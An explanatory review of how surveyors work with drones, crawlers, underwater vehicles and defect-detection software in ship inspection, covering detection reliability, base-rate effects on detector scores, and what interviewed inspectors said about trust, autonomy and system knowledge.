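# Human-autonomy teaming in ship inspection: trust, system knowledge and level of autonomy

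## What does a ship inspector do, and which parts do robots now do?

Human-autonomy teaming means people working with systems that can make some decisions, each depending on the other to reach a shared goal. In ship inspection, the people are mainly surveyors, who examine a ship and decide whether it meets the rules. The systems are drones, crawling robots and underwater vehicles, along with software that picks out defects in images. A surveyor usually works for a classification society, an organisation that sets technical rules for ships and checks whether ships meet them. Classification societies often carry out these checks on behalf of the flag state, the country where the ship is registered and whose law requires it to carry valid safety certificates.

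Ship surveys run on a five-year cycle. *Recent developments in remote inspections of ship structures* (Poggi, Gaggero and colleagues, 2020) describes three types. An annual survey takes one or two days and is done mostly by eye. An intermediate survey, near the middle of the cycle, takes three or four days and includes a closer look at a few parts, such as ballast tanks. A special survey, every five years, takes a week or two and covers every compartment. Surveyors don't look at all the steel; they follow checklists that specify which parts to inspect for the ship's type and age. In an overall survey, they look from some distance to judge the general condition and find places that need more attention. In a close-up survey, they examine the structure from a distance at which it is normally within reach of the hand, and record cracks, local damage and the thickness of the steel.

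### One ballast tank, from the plan to the certificate

A bulk carrier carries loose dry cargo such as ore or grain, and its ballast tanks hold seawater to keep it stable when it sails empty. When a surveyor inspects one of these tanks without robots during the ship's special survey, much of the effort goes into getting the surveyor safely to the steel. The crew or a shipyard empties, cleans, ventilates and lights the tank, then puts up ladders or staging so that the surveyor can reach the upper structure. Someone also tests the air. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, revised its recommendations on entering such spaces in June 2025. *Beyond the checklist* (Arora, 2026) reports that an entry permit may now last no more than eight hours and that nobody may go in alone.

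Using a robot shifts some of that effort into planning. Bureau Veritas' *Remote Inspection Techniques* (2025), a guidance note from the French classification society, sets out the steps. The owner checks whether the rules allow a robot for the survey and hires a service supplier, an outside firm that the society has approved where its rules require that. The supplier studies the drawings, picks a machine and writes an inspection plan that covers which areas to inspect, at what range and by what route, and what happens if the machine fails or gets lost. The owner approves the plan and sends it to the society for agreement. For ships in the IMO's enhanced survey programme, such as bulk carriers, the flag state must also confirm the use of the robot. The plan should also give the surveyor a live view of the results, for instance on a second screen, and allow for a traditional inspection if the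 surveyor wants one.

On the day of the inspection, the surveyor, the ship's master or a representative, the yard and the supplier meet to go through the plan and the risks. One person then pilots the drone while another looks after batteries and cable. The surveyor watches the video and tells the pilot where to go. The surveyor is looking for rust, pitting, failed coating, bent plates and cracks, and a finding is of little use without its position. Poggi and colleagues give a typical report entry: a crack at the toe of a bracket, on the third frame forward of the aft bulkhead of hold 3, half a metre above the lower stool. In trials at the University of Genoa, the same researchers found that pilots often lacked the vocabulary of ship structure, and that a surveyor who looked only at the screen could lose track of where in the ship the camera was.

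The next step is to measure how thick the steel still is after corrosion. An ultrasonic probe held against the plate does this by timing an echo from the far side, and it needs a clean surface. Surveyors call a badly thinned plate "wasted". Bureau Veritas requires these readings to be taken together with the close-up survey, in the same areas, so if a drone can film but cannot measure, the owner still has to provide scaffolding or other temporary access for a person with a probe.

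The supplier then writes the report, with photographs and a position for every finding. The report's summary table separates areas that the robot covered without remarks from areas that a person must inspect without it. The operators, the owner's representative and the surveyor all sign, but the surveyor decides whether to accept the evidence, ask for more, or require repairs. The classification society renews the ship's class on that basis, along with the statutory certificates where the flag state has delegated them.

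A mistake at this stage can stay hidden until the next survey. Waves flex the hull and lengthen a missed crack, and a plate thinner than recorded may buckle or puncture under a load it should have carried. Water can then reach the cargo or a neighbouring compartment, and in the worst case the hull fails. Most recent losses of bulk carriers had other causes, though. Dry Cargo International's *INTERCARGO Bulk Carrier Casualty Report 2025* lists 20 ships and 89 lives lost between 2015 and 2024. Groundings made up 45% of the ship losses. Liquefied cargo killed 55 people and shifting cargo killed another 12, which leaves 22 deaths from all other causes. Because all these ships sailed under the existing survey regime, the figures cannot show how many losses it prevented, so they don't justify looser surveys.

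### Why owners and societies want robots

The first reason usually given for using robots is the danger of enclosed spaces, such as tanks, holds and other compartments with few openings and poor ventilation. An often-cited figure is 1,010 deaths in 25 years. Christophe Chauviere, a senior vice-president at Bureau Veritas, uses it to argue for drones in The Maritime Executive's *Why Remote Inspection Supports Operational Imperatives*. Arora traces it to a submission that the International Bulk Terminals Association (IBTA) made to the IMO (CCC 11/15/3), with research by Vistrato. The figure covers ships of all types from 2000 to 2024 and includes at least 700 crew and 310 shore workers. *Enclosed space fatalities aboard ships for the period 2000 to 2024*, an abstract on the website of the shipmasters' federation IFSMA, matches that period and scope and lists easing time pressure in shipping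 as one aim of the research.

The IBTA total includes falls, drowning and crushing as well as bad air. Dry Bulk Magazine's *Marine expert calls for new engineering solutions* described it as far higher than earlier studies had suggested. The wide definition probably explains part of the difference. InterManager's *The analysis of enclosed-space accidents on board ships* (2026) counts only asphyxiation and poisoning, from 1996 to May 2026. Cargo holds and their access points account for 47% of those accidents. The access points seem to be especially deadly. The Nautical Institute's *Analysis of accidents on bulk carriers* lists at least 118 deaths from asphyxiation on ships with solid bulk cargoes, including 86 on hold ladders or in the access trunks around them and 27 in the holds.

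A drone that takes off from outside the space spares the surveyor that climb. It is unclear how many of the 1,010 deaths this could have prevented. Both the IBTA and InterManager divide the dead into crew and people from shore, a group that includes the stevedores who load and unload cargo, and neither division shows how many had gone in for a survey. Robots also add a small risk, because a drone stuck at the bottom of a tank gives people a new reason to go in. InterManager lists entering an unsafe space for a quick look or to rescue a colleague among the recurring causes of death. Poggi and colleagues note that recovering a drone can be dangerous or impossible, and that operators often write it off.

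Nearly all the figures on time and money are company claims. In a press release, Bureau Veritas (2026) states that a conventional ballast-tank inspection sends five to seven people into the tank, and estimates that its drone method cuts the risk of entry by 60 to 70%. Chauviere gives the same percentage for the number of entries rather than the risk. He also reports 57% shorter lead times, 54% lower costs than with rope access and scaffolding, and 62% fewer working hours. Those savings come from more than 90 tanks on floating oil and gas units off Angola, Nigeria and Congo. The percentages may not carry over to trading ships, because these units stay in one place and the cost of a day out of service is quite different from that of a bulk carrier's day in port.

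### The machines, and what "autonomous" means

Aerial drones visually inspect holds and empty tanks. In a cargo hold, the drone has to cover a large open volume quickly. In a ballast tank, it may have to pass through a manhole 400 millimetres square, and builders fit a cage around it to protect it in collisions. GPS does not work inside a steel hull. The propellers stir up dust, and in a tight space their airflow circles back and makes the drone unstable. A battery may last only minutes, so some drones are powered through a cable, which allows longer flights but can snag.

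Magnetic crawlers drive on the steel, gripping it with a force of two to five times their own weight. Because they touch the steel, they are well suited to measuring its thickness, and they work best on large flat plating. Many of them can't cross stiffeners, the ribs that run across a ship's plates, so Poggi and colleagues judged crawlers in 2020 to be a poor fit for ballast tanks and for holds with exposed framing. Underwater vehicles inspect the outer hull below the waterline, or a tank that is still full, and spare divers the work. They usually trail a cable for live video, and someone has to clean off any marine growth before their cameras can show the steel. No single machine can do everything a surveyor does in a tank, which includes climbing around obstacles, touching and smelling the steel, and tapping it with a hammer.

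People in the trade use "autonomous" for largely unrelated abilities. Under *remote control*, a pilot steers and a person studies the pictures. Bureau Veritas wrote in 2025 that most platforms still worked this way. *Autonomous movement* means the machine steers itself for at least part of the job, often along a path someone has mapped beforehand. Poggi and colleagues called even the advanced robots of 2020 "not fully autonomous", because a person had to supply the route and a surveyor might still interrupt to ask for another angle. *Automated defect recognition* involves only the data, in which machine-learning software marks likely corrosion, cracks, dents or failed coating during the inspection or afterwards.

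Any of these can occur without the others. In a pilot project that Bureau Veritas (2025) described, a drone filmed two ballast tanks on a floating production vessel in West Africa, and software turned the data into a 3D model with an analysis of the corrosion. That software would work equally well on footage from a hand-flown drone. A crawler that finds its own way along a hull may bring back only video for a person to watch. In April 2026, it was still unclear whether robots that roam the hull and inspect it continuously suit inspection tasks, and whether their data is good enough for class use. ABS (2026), the American classification society, agreed that month with the firm Fleet Robotics to assess both questions.

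### Remote techniques, remote surveys and their use in 2026

In a remote inspection technique (RIT), a surveyor on board the ship surveys its structure without direct physical access, for example by using a drone inside a tank. In a remote survey, no surveyor is on board. The two terms are easily confused, as Chauviere's article shows. He recommends remote surveys for when war in the Middle East keeps surveyors from travelling, then moves on to RIT, which still requires a surveyor to travel to the ship.

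Bureau Veritas runs separate networks for RIT and remote surveys, and all the figures here are its own. In May 2026 it said it had about seven RIT centres with more than 15 qualified drone surveyors, up from five in early 2025, and planned to have 16 centres with over 40 surveyors by the end of the year. Its *Remote augmented surveys* lists eight centres and over 125 surveyors for remote surveys, which the company has carried out since 2020. With roughly two drone surveyors per centre, RIT is a specialist service so far, at least at this society.

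The company's own RIT service also changes who does what. Its guidance for outside suppliers recommends an inspection team of at least two people in addition to the surveyor. In the method it advertises for its centres, the surveyor deploys the drone personally, with one companion on deck. This removes the translation between pilot and surveyor that caused problems in Genoa, but it means one person has to handle the aircraft and search for cracks at the same time.

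### When a tool becomes a teammate

Research on human-autonomy teaming distinguishes several terms that people often blur in ordinary speech. *Level of autonomy* is how far a system carries out a given task without human decision or control. It applies to each task separately, so a drone may hold its position by itself while a pilot chooses where it goes. *System trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a technical system when its failure would matter. *Reliance* is acting on the system's output or leaving it in control. A surveyor who doubts a drone's video but accepts it because the ship sails that evening is relying on the drone without trusting it much. *System knowledge* is a person's understanding of a system's logic, processes, capabilities and limits, such as knowing that glare from a lamp on an oily surface can hide a defect.

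By these definitions, a remotely controlled drone is a weak example of a team member, because it makes no decisions that affect the survey. The surveyor and the pilot depend on each other's decisions, but trusting the drone is much like trusting a torch or an ultrasonic probe. A machine that chooses its own path is a stronger example, because the path determines what the surveyor sees. Software that marks defects is stronger still, because the marks can influence where the surveyor looks. At Bureau Veritas, software analyses the drone's images before a surveyor validates the findings, so the software may be more of a teammate than the drone is.

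## How reliably do people and machines find defects in a ship's structure?

A surveyor can put too much or too little trust in a drone's footage or a program's list of suspected defects. *Calibrated trust* matches what a system can do in the conditions at hand. Overtrust exceeds that, and undertrust falls short of it. Telling them apart requires measuring how often the system finds the defects that are present, and how often a surveyor with a torch would have found them. For ships, there is little data even on human surveyors. The US Ship Structure Committee's *Relation of Inspection Findings to Fatigue Reliability* (1990) reported that limited information made the reliability of inspection very difficult to assess, and few measurements have been published since.

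### Hits, misses and false alarms

An inspector who reports a real crack scores a *hit*, and one who fails to report it scores a *miss*. Reporting a crack in sound steel is a *false alarm*, which engineers call a false call. The fourth outcome, passing sound steel as sound, is so common that people rarely count it.

The *probability of detection* (POD) is the share of real defects that an inspection finds, or hits divided by hits plus misses. Large defects are easier to see, so engineers usually draw POD as a curve that rises with crack length. The Ship Structure Committee's *Inspection of Marine Structures* (1996), written by engineers at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that a single curve may be useless for ships because light, dirt, access and the inspector's experience could make results vary too much for cracks of the same length. It suggested a baseline curve with multipliers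 for the conditions, much as builders estimate labour productivity, but the engineers didn't have the data to draw one.

POD also determines how much a clean inspection lowers the estimated chance of a defect. Engineers use inspection results to update the estimated chance that a structure will fail, as *A Probabilistic Method for Quantifying Uncertainty in Crack Detection* (2025) describes. Suppose they estimate a 10% chance of a crack in a bracket, and the inspector reports none. The chance drops to about 1% if the inspector finds 90% of such cracks, but only to about 5% if the inspector finds half of them.

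A high POD can still come from a bad inspector, since someone who reports every weld as cracked never misses one. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, deals with this by separating *sensitivity*, how well someone can tell defects from sound steel, from the *criterion*, how much evidence they want before they report. In its simplest form the measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

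where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. An inspector with a d′ of 2 might find 84% of defects and wrongly report 16% of the sound spots. The same inspector, with the same eyes and knowledge but more reluctant to report, might find 50% and wrongly report 2%. Both results lie on one curve, so comparing the hit rates alone would suggest a difference in skill where the only difference is in willingness to speak up.

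### What people find by eye

An oil tanker's tank can be the size of a large gymnasium. The Berkeley engineers quote a description in which the inspector climbs in with a flashlight and a hammer and must be able to find a 25 mm crack in the framing of the far corner. The US Coast Guard estimated that on tankers above 200,000 tonnes deadweight, inspectors in drydock could adequately examine less than 20% of the internal structure without staging and lights.

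The engineers interviewed nine inspectors, including some of the most senior in the profession. Hardly any would estimate their own hit rate, but they said they would typically detect a crack at a length of two to three inches (about 50 to 75 mm).

To check this, the engineers used the records of two sister tankers. The owner usually hired commercial inspectors to inspect the tanks at sea, some months before a repair, and then had the tanks inspected again in the yard. The engineers treated the yard's list of cracks as the truth. They counted a crack found in both inspections as a hit and one found only in the yard as a miss.

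On the first ship, in November 1986, the inspectors worked in rain and under time pressure, and mud covered some of the important places. They reported no side-shell cracks in the two tanks they checked for them. The yard then found cracks along the length of the ship. The surprised owner immediately sent inspectors into the second ship and told them exactly where to look, and they found roughly half of the cracks that the yard later reported. The detection rate was high only for cracks longer than 150 mm, two to three times the length that the inspectors in the interviews had named. It also varied within the ship, from nearly every crack on some bulkheads to none in the upper part of one tank, where many of the cracks were at least 100 mm long. In 1990 another pair of inspections of the second ship showed very good detection on one set of bulkheads and none on the side shell, and the engineers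 had no explanation for the difference.

"About half" is a rough figure that could be too high or too low. The yard must have missed cracks too, which makes the hit rate look better than it was. But five or six months passed between the two inspections in 1987, so some of the cracks the inspectors at sea appeared to miss may not have existed yet. Those inspectors also only had to establish whether the second ship had the first ship's problem, and may well have moved on once they had seen enough cracks to say yes. They were not class surveyors carrying out a special survey. The system did work in that the owner learned of the cracks before they threatened either ship.

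Evidence about classification societies is even scarcer. In 1986 an oil-industry group compared owners' inspections of mobile drilling rigs with those of the societies. The Ship Structure Committee quotes the group's conclusion that the societies were "either not detecting, failing to document, and/or accepting" cracks on a substantial number of rigs. These are very different problems, and accepting a harmless crack may not be a mistake.

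Visual inspection has been tested under more controlled conditions on road bridges. In *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I*, a study for the US Federal Highway Administration, Moore, Phares and colleagues (2001) had 49 state bridge inspectors carry out ten inspection tasks on seven bridges, with identical tools and a lift where needed. Observers recorded what each inspector did, and the researchers already knew of defects that the inspectors should find. In the in-depth inspections, which are meant to find such defects, only 3.9% of weld inspections correctly identified crack indications. When teams surveyed a concrete deck for separated layers, 6 of 22 estimated the extent of the separation to within five percentage points of the true figure.

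The inspectors also graded the overall condition of the main parts of each bridge, and each part received four or five different grades on average. In the researchers' statistical model, only 68% of grades fell within one point of the average. The grades appeared to correlate with the inspectors' near vision, the strength of the light and how rushed they were. The results of the in-depth inspections appeared to correlate with the inspectors' comfort at heights and the time they took. These correlations don't establish that changing any one of these factors would improve inspections.

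The 3.9% is not a ship surveyor's hit rate, because the welds, defects and training were different, and in a close-up survey the surveyor examines places where cracks are likely. The finding that inspectors disagree probably applies better to surveyors, since they also grade coating and corrosion by eye. If two competent people can judge the same steel differently, a robot whose result differs from one surveyor's is not necessarily wrong.

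For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reliability Assessment of Remote Visual Examination* (2018), researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory ran blind trials in which professional inspection teams used remote cameras to search metal and ceramic samples for cracks. Detection depended most on how wide a crack had opened, because a wider opening makes a darker line. Length had only a weak effect. The teams had more trouble when a crack lay near scratches, ripples in a weld or the weld's edge, where shadows fall. Having a second analyst review the findings seemed to reduce false alarms.

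A long but tightly closed crack may be nearly invisible on drone video, and a probability-of-detection (POD) curve based on length alone would not reflect this. The trial conditions were also easier than those in a ballast tank. The researchers deliberately left out oxide deposits, murky water and the effect of the device carrying the camera, and said that these would change performance in the field.

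### Why people miss rare defects

Most of the steel a surveyor inspects is sound. When *prevalence*, the share of inspected items that have a defect, is low, people tend to miss a larger share of the defects that do exist. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. The evidence comes mainly from laboratory experiments in which volunteers search for a target, such as a weapon in X-ray images of luggage. Experimenters vary how often the target appears, but the individual images are no harder when it is rare.

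Inspectors miss more defects when defects are rare, partly because their criterion for reporting one shifts. After a long run of sound steel, an ambiguous dark line looks more like a scratch, and the inspector wants more evidence before calling it a crack. If one spot in a hundred has a defect, and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, an inspector should report a defect only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to appear on a defective spot as on a sound one. But on a ship a miss can be far worse than a false alarm, which may require only a second look, so minimising the number of errors is the wrong goal. People also learn how long a fruitless search usually takes and start to give up sooner. They never see the defects they miss this way, so asking them to be less strict about reporting won't recover those defects.

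It is uncertain how strong the effect is among surveyors. They are trained, they can stop and go back, and their checklists direct them to the details that usually crack, so defects are more prevalent among the things they examine closely. In the case of the two tankers, the inspectors who knew what to look for found many more cracks, which fits the idea that expectation matters. But the inspectors, the weather and the mud also differed, so the case can't isolate the effect of expectation. Knowledge can also mislead inspectors. The Berkeley engineers noted that inspectors who feel they know an old ship well may overlook a defect in an unexpected place.

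Software with a fixed threshold, by contrast, uses the same cutoff for every image, however few of the earlier ones showed defects.

### What ROBINS tested

ROBINS (Robotics Technology for Inspection of Ships), a three-year EU project that began in 2018, provides the most direct comparison of robots with conventional ship inspection. It used two types of drone and a magnetic crawler. For the tests, the University of Genoa built a steel structure 7 metres long, 4 wide and 4 high, using plates from ships that had spent years at sea so that the rust, pitting, cracks and dents were real.

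Poggi and colleagues laid out routes through a ship's structure, with defects and printed markers to find along the way. A class surveyor inspected the routes on foot, and a team made up of a robot, its pilot and a ship superintendent did the same inspection remotely. Both took about the same time and got very similar results, and only one point with a defect was missed.

That is encouraging, but the trial was small. It compared one surveyor with one team and scored them on time and on whether they found and located the points, but not on false alarms. A set route also removes much of the search, because somebody has already decided where to go. Near-perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a system that finds 90% of defects has almost a 5% chance of finding 29 out of 29. To show with 95% confidence that a system finds at least 90% of defects, a tester needs 29 defects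 with no misses, or 46 with one miss, and the same number again for each size and type of defect that matters.

The project's leaders made bolder claims in *Robot-assisted ship inspections sail towards certification*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's service for research results. They describe the robots as "faster, cheaper and safer", and Alessandro Maccari of the Italian classification society RINA speaks of "proving equivalence" with traditional inspection. The article mentions field trials as well as the test structure, but gives no figures for hits, misses or false alarms. In September 2023, *Application of Virtual Reality for Remote Ship Inspections and Surveys*, by Sheriff, Anantharaman and colleagues, still listed the lack of a standard for equivalence between remote-assisted and onboard surveys among the criticisms of the field.

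Equivalence is also a modest target. Poggi and colleagues say the aim for now is to match the quality of a human surveyor's information, not exceed it. If people find half of the cracks in some part of a tank, a robot could match them and still miss half. Coverage may be the stronger argument for robots. A surveyor looks closely at a few selected points, while a drone can film a much larger part of the structure. Whether the extra footage leads to more findings depends on who or what examines it, and software is the obvious candidate.

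### What a detector's score means

ROBINS also developed machine-learning software, but the CORDIS article does not give its accuracy. Only about 13% of the research that Sheriff and colleagues reviewed focused on detection algorithms, compared with 30% on vehicle design. The researchers in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission trials left out automated image analysis because they did not consider it mature enough at the time.

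Developers usually test such software by collecting photographs, having people mark the defects, training the program on most of the pictures and scoring it on the rest. The score typically includes *recall*, the share of marked defects that the program finds, and *precision*, the share of its flags that are right. Recall is a hit rate, but it counts only the defects that somebody could see in the photograph. If a crack is hidden under mud or too tight to show up on camera, nobody marks it, so missing it doesn't lower the program's score. The nuclear trials avoided this problem because the researchers had made the samples and knew where the cracks were.

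Test results also depend on how the developer divides the pictures between training and testing. Neighbouring frames of one video show nearly the same steel, so if some are used for training and others for testing, the program's score is inflated by tanks it has already seen. A fairer test uses whole ships that were left out of training, preferably with a different coating, a different camera and worse light. Results on clear, well-lit photographs of obvious rust give a surveyor little evidence of whether the program can find a hairline crack in a dirty tank, and a single score for "defects" can hide the fact that it detects rust well and cracks poorly.

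Even an accurate score can mislead about how a detector will perform in use. In an invented example, a drone brings back 1,000 images, of which 20 show a defect. The detector finds 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 5% of the sound images. It therefore catches 18 defects and misses 2, and it flags 49 of the 980 sound images and passes the other 931. Of its 67 flags, 18 are right, or about 27%. Of the 933 images it passes, 931 are sound, or 99.8%.

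The detector is useful even though only 27% of its flags are correct. A flagged image is about 13 times as likely to show a defect as an image picked at random, and a surveyor can find 18 of the 20 defects by looking at 67 images.

The 99.8% is more dangerous, because it makes the detector look nearly perfect. A program that never flagged anything would be correct for 98% of the images it cleared, since only 2% of the images have a defect. The detector cuts the chance of a defect in a cleared image from 2% to about 0.2%, which is useful, but one defect in ten is still among the images that nobody plans to check. Neither percentage indicates whether the two missed defects are specks of rust or the cracks that matter most, and neither covers the steel that the drone did not film.

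Both figures also change from ship to ship, even if the detector works exactly as well on each:

| Images with a defect, per 1,000 | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Flags that are right | Clear images that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 49.9 | 3.5% | 99.98% |
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 49 | 27% | 99.8% |
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 40 | 82% | 97.4% |

Almost every flag is false on a nearly new ship, while most are right on a badly corroded one. The surveyor may therefore come to rely on the detector on the corroded ship, where it misses 20 defects instead of 2. A percentage measured on one ship doesn't necessarily apply to the next. The surveyor needs the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate, measured on similar steel in similar conditions, and a rough idea of how many defects to expect.

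## What have ship inspectors said about working with autonomous robots?

Researchers have asked people in the trade what they expect of robots and what would make them accept one. Much of this work comes from BUGWRIGHT2, an EU-funded project that ran from January 2020 to March 2024, according to the partner page *BUGWRIGHT2*. Few researchers have measured robots' hit and false-alarm rates on ships.

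### The robots and their interfaces

According to CORDIS, the project set out to inspect and clean the outer hulls of ships with three kinds of machine. Aerial drones and small autonomous underwater vehicles survey the hull, and teams of crawlers with magnetic wheels work directly on the plating. The project therefore focused mainly on the outside of the ship rather than on ballast tanks or cargo holds, where surveyors face the dangers of enclosed spaces.

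Each crawler has to determine its position on a large, nearly featureless surface. CORDIS's *Autonomous Robotic Inspection and Maintenance on Ship Hulls and Storage Tanks*, a catalogue of the project's reports and publications, includes work on locating a robot by ultrasound that travels through the plate and reflects off its welds and edges. The engineers also worked on locating defects in the steel by combining such signals from several positions, a method called acoustic tomography.

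The robots were meant to follow a route calculated in advance and look for corrosion, cracks and damaged coating. *BUGWRIGHT2 remote inspection techniques in medium and small-sized Scandinavian ports* (Pastra, Johansson and colleagues, 2024) describes the current use of remote inspection techniques as "supervised autonomy", because a human surveyor still has to oversee the work.

Overseeing several robots is difficult with a single video feed. *Trust and Acceptance of Multi-Robot Systems "in the Wild"* (Schroepfer, Schauffel and colleagues, 2023) describes a web page where anyone involved can check the state of every robot from any connected device. People can also see where the robots are in space through virtual reality (VR), in which a headset replaces the user's view with a computer-generated scene, or augmented reality (AR), in which a device adds information to the user's view of the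 real surroundings. Users can choose a display that suits their role. *Navigating Real-World Complexity* (Schroepfer, Gründling and colleagues, 2024) presents this mixture of media as a way to balance the needs of different groups in a project with 21 partners.

The interface was also supposed to help these groups form similar mental models, the understanding people use to predict what a robot will do. In the 2023 paper, Schroepfer and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a robot moving erratically and suspects a fault, but then decides the movement is normal because the operator seems calm. This helps if the operator knows the robot well, but if the operator has missed a fault, the observer wrongly dismisses a reasonable suspicion.

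The engineers tried the robots on a mock-up hull at sea and on a Portuguese navy ship near the end of its service. They also used sugar-beet storage tanks on land as a safer substitute for oil tanks. In CORDIS's *Robot inspections could transform maritime operations*, project coordinator Cédric Pradalier says a key success was that some classification societies came to accept robotic inspection as a viable procedure. The article doesn't include detection rates.

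### What 23 people in the trade asked for

Lakeside Labs, a partner in the project, described the goal as inspection and cleaning "with minimal user intervention". People in the trade were less eager to let the robots work on their own. Psychologists on the project interviewed 23 experts from shipyards, service suppliers, shipowners and ship inspectors in hour-long video calls. They grouped the answers by theme and published a selection under three headings: level of autonomy, system trust and system knowledge.

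The psychologists chose those headings partly because earlier research had studied the topics thoroughly, so these may not be the topics that worried the interviewees most. The published extracts also rarely come with the speaker's job or the number of others who agreed. The job matters because a surveyor, who signs for the result, may mean something different by demanding human control than a supplier who sells the robot's services.

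The interviewees wanted different levels of autonomy for different tasks. They expected the crawlers to be fairly autonomous and the aerial drones less so. They thought the right level under water was unclear for now, because live video and positioning are harder there. They wanted people to decide which areas of the ship to inspect and to make the final evaluation on which the certificate depends.

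That division leaves out what happens between the two decisions. A surveyor might choose the tank and make the final evaluation, but see only the images that software has selected. For the judgement to be human in more than name, the surveyor would also need some control over that selection or a way to check the images the software left out.

The interviewees also wanted the robots to be autonomous enough that people could do other work during an inspection, but one said that humans need "a feeling of control over the swarm teams". These wishes are hard to satisfy together because someone busy with other work is less likely to notice that a robot needs help. Operators could also feel in control without being able to intervene effectively. For example, a display of moving robots and a stop button may reassure an operator who would not know when to press it.

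The interviewees described ship inspection as a traditional field with "high rigidity, low technology trust, and high skepticism". They also saw a risk in testing robots with users too early or too late. If the robots fail in an early test, users may lose trust, which later improvements don't easily restore. Developers who wait too long presumably learn what users need when the design is already hard to change.

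A surveyor who doubts a new robot may be judging it correctly rather than undertrusting it, since few robots in ship inspection come with a measured detection rate. The interviewees asked for realistic expectations and precise examples of what a system can and cannot do, particularly when it navigates and works out its own position. For example, a surveyor might be told that a crawler tracks its position to within a few centimetres on flat plating but loses it after crossing a weld. The surveyor could then decide which of the crawler's findings need a second look.

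On knowledge, the interviewees wanted two-way communication, with the robot warning the person when something is wrong and the person able to step in based on long experience or intuition. They also named practical features, such as a safe mode and a proximity sensor. People would have to learn new tasks, they said, including flying drones and calibrating robots.

Warnings can help only with problems that the robot detects. A drone can report a weak battery or a lost position, but it can't warn anyone that its software has mistaken a crack for a scratch. Only the inspector can catch that error, and the interviews can't show whether an inspector's intuition is more accurate than the software. Bridge inspectors in the US highway study often disagreed about the same structure, which is a reason not to assume that experienced inspectors always judge better.

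One interviewee demanded that robots be sensitive to the ship's structure with a reliability of "100 out of 100". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with calibrated trust, which assumes that a system sometimes fails and that people know roughly when. No test could establish perfect reliability. Even 100 successes in 100 independent trials would show only that reliability is at least 97%, with 95% confidence. Human inspectors don't seem to meet this standard either, since they missed many cracks on the two tankers.

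The remark may have had a narrower meaning, though. Being sensitive to the structure could mean that the robot must not hit or damage it, which is a reasonable thing to be strict about. It could also mean that the robot should get the same reading when it measures the same plate twice. A developer can test for that, but a gauge that is wrong by the same amount every time would pass.

One question the psychologists attribute specifically to hull inspectors is whether the system would last a long time without losing quality. A successful demonstration can't show this. Cameras get scratched, sensors drift, and developers update software, so what a surveyor learned about a robot's abilities in its first year may be out of date by its fifth.

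### What trust depends on besides the robot

The interviewees talked mostly about machines, but a surveyor's willingness to use one also depends on the organisations involved. The project publication *Building a trust ecosystem for remote inspection technologies in ship hull inspections* (2022), by Aspasia Pastra, Nathalie Schauffel, Thomas Ellwart and Tafsir Johansson, identifies three elements as the most vital to trust: technical robustness and safety, data governance, and regulation and policies. According to the paper, trust may also vary with the skills of the people involved, the age and type of the ship, and conditions such as underwater visibility.

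Only the first of the three elements is directly about how well the robot works. Data governance covers matters such as who may see and store the pictures, and regulation determines whether a survey done with a robot counts. Both are good reasons for an owner to accept a robot, but trust could rise because the contracts and rules had improved while the robot's detection rate stayed the same. Approval by a classification society gives a surveyor some evidence about performance if the society first tested the robot on real defects, but much less if it mainly checked the supplier's paperwork and training.

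The remarks about the ship and the water fit calibrated trust better. A surveyor who relies on an underwater vehicle in a clear harbour but doubts it in a muddy one is responding to water clarity, which affects the pictures.

The project's psychologists also wrote a guide for developers and employers, *Human-Robot Teams* (Schauffel, Gründling and colleagues, 2022), which was not peer reviewed. It covers 14 psychological topics that they considered essential for acceptance, drawn from the literature and expert interviews. For each topic, it summarises the research, suggests reading and gives recommendations for BUGWRIGHT2. It starts from the idea that robots change people's tasks, roles and responsibilities, so people can resist even a robot that works well if it makes their jobs worse. The guide is useful as a checklist, but the division into 14 topics is the researchers' own, and nobody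 had measured how much each topic affects whether surveyors accept a robot.

### Owners, ports and classification societies

Shipowners have been more enthusiastic, at least in public. After Bureau Veritas tried out remote techniques on a bulk carrier, Milena Pappas of the shipping company Oceanbulk Maritime praised them in CORDIS's *A big step forward for ship remote inspection technologies*. She thought they would be most useful in the upper parts of cargo holds and in full ballast tanks, and said that drones and underwater vehicles could complete all the close-up inspections and thickness measurements more safely and quickly. Owners have good reasons to like a faster method, since they pay for staging and lose income while a ship is idle, and they don't have to decide from the video whether a bracket is cracked.

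Classification societies sell surveys that use the technology, and their executives tend to write about it favourably. Tremblay (2025), a vice-president of ABS, argues in *Remote Inspections Support Safety and Efficiency* that remote inspection technologies are redefining how societies and regulators verify compliance. A May 2026 interview in the shipping magazine Naftika Chronika described surveyors as spending less time gathering evidence and more time interpreting and validating it.

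This would be a large change for surveyors, and it may have drawbacks. When surveyors inspect a tank on foot, they gather and interpret evidence at the same time. They move the lamp when they see a stain, and scrape off the rust when they hear a dull sound under the hammer. A surveyor who receives finished footage can interpret only what another person or a program selected for filming. The interviewees wanted to be able to interrupt a robot's mission, which would preserve some of the surveyor's freedom to follow up on what they see, if they watch during the flight and not the next day.

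The clearest figures on trust in remote techniques come from port security officers, who don't survey ships. In April 2023, Pastra and colleagues held a two-hour discussion with 17 officers from Denmark, Sweden and Norway, almost all from small ports. The officers used a polling app to answer 16 questions, including two about trustworthiness. When asked whether they considered drones and remotely operated underwater vehicles trustworthy, 41% (seven people) were neutral and 35% (six people) chose "rather yes".

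Only about four of the 17 ports (24%) used underwater vehicles, so many of the officers were rating at least one technology that their own port did not use. The session leader came from the World Maritime University, a member of BUGWRIGHT2, and had presented the project to the officers beforehand, which may have made their answers more favorable. The officers' practical remarks are more informative than the percentages. They reported that passing ships stir up sediment that obscures the view from underwater vehicles, that currents push the vehicles out of position, and that salt, damp and wind threaten drones. All of the officers wanted the IMO to set a global framework.

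Trivyza, Johansson and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric approaches to remote inspection techniques for seagoing vessels*, address how feedback from end users affects the accuracy of the technology and the development of policy. Schmitz (2025) interviewed potential operators of an autonomous underwater vehicle about what would make it trustworthy and why they would want it to act alone or under human control. Operating such a vehicle differs from certifying a hull, but both jobs involve relying on a machine that is out of sight.

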